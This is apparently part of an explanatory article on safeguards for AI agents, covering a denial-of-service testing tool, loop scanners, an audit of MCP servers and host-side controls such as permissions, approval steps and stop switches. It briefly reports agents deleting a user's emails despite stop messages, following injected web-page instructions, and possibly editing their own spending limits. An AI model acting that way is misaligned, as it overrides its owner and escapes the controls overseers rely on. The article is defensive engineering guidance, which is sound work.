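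Testing an agent with AgentDoS took about six hours of processor time and cost $44 in model fees on average. The researchers gave each agent the minimum memory and disk space it required, so a larger machine would take longer to fill. The reported detection rate of 94.7% accounts for only two missed flaws, which the researchers found by examining 103 of the roughly 2,000 operations that AgentDoS hadn't flagged. If the rest contained flaws at the same rate, the tool would have missed about 40 in total, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

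Developers can use Hou and colleagues' code scanner to find loops without limits. A general coding assistant based on the same model found 50 of the scanner's 68 confirmed cases, but hit a time or error limit in 75 of 264 projects. This comparison favours the scanner because it includes only cases the scanner found. When the researchers checked the extra alerts from the assistant and another method, they found seven cases the scanner had missed. Hou and colleagues recommend that agent frameworks apply a default budget to every path that can repeat, and that developers limit rounds, retries and the size of the history.

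Few MCP projects contain such limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen repositories for MCP servers and connection software. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard, and none had all four. Nine limited repeated rounds or calls, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited input size and one limited cost.

With a sample of this size, the true share of servers with any safeguard could be between about 12% and 27%. The audit also couldn't detect limits that an operator sets outside the code. It covered only servers, whereas the researchers argue that the host should enforce these limits. The result shows that a host can't rely on the servers it connects to for these limits, but it doesn't show how many hosts lack their own.

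### Controls that don't depend on the model

A spending cap wouldn't have saved Summer Yue's emails, because deleting an inbox costs very little. To prevent harmful actions, the host has to restrict what the agent can do.

Narrow permissions are the most dependable restriction. The shop's host could give the agent a read-only account for the live database and full access to a copy. The database will then reject any change to the live data, whether the agent has forgotten the owner's rule at round twenty or is following an instruction from a malicious web page. The host can also restrict software installation to an approved list, and a cloud account can allow one small server but not five large ones. But permissions do little to prevent harmful text, because a hijacked model that writes malware for its own user needs only the ability to reply.

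Some restricted actions are eventually necessary, such as converting the date column in the live database. The host can hold the tool call until the owner approves it, and the approval should apply only to that command. The owner should see the exact command and the number of records it will change, because the agent's description may be wrong.

Approval steps have the weaknesses that Microsoft's testers exploited. If a host asks about every file edit, the owner is more likely to miss the important request. The host should ask rarely and track the combined effect of small steps, such as the total number of records changed in a session. None of the studies in this section measured how carefully busy owners read such requests, so the argument for approval rests on reasoning about how the control works, not on test results.

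A stop control also has to work without the model's cooperation, unlike the messages Yue sent her agent. It should end the loop, cancel waiting tool calls and shut down any other agents the agent has started. It should also withdraw the agent's credentials, in case a program the agent launched is still running. Only the owner or operator should be able to use the control, because otherwise an attacker could halt the agent with a line of text on a web page.

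Stopping an agent halfway through a change can also cause damage. If the shop's owner stops the agent during the date conversion, some records could be left in the new format and others in the old. The host can avoid this by running the conversion as a single database transaction, which either finishes completely or leaves the data unchanged.

All these controls have to be out of the agent's reach. A coding agent with full access to a computer could edit the file that contains its own spending limit, perhaps while trying to fix an error that the limit caused. Park and Choi kept their visitor simulator on a separate network and confirmed before every run that the agent's side couldn't connect to it. A developer can test a host similarly by trying to change the limits from inside the agent's environment before giving the agent real work.
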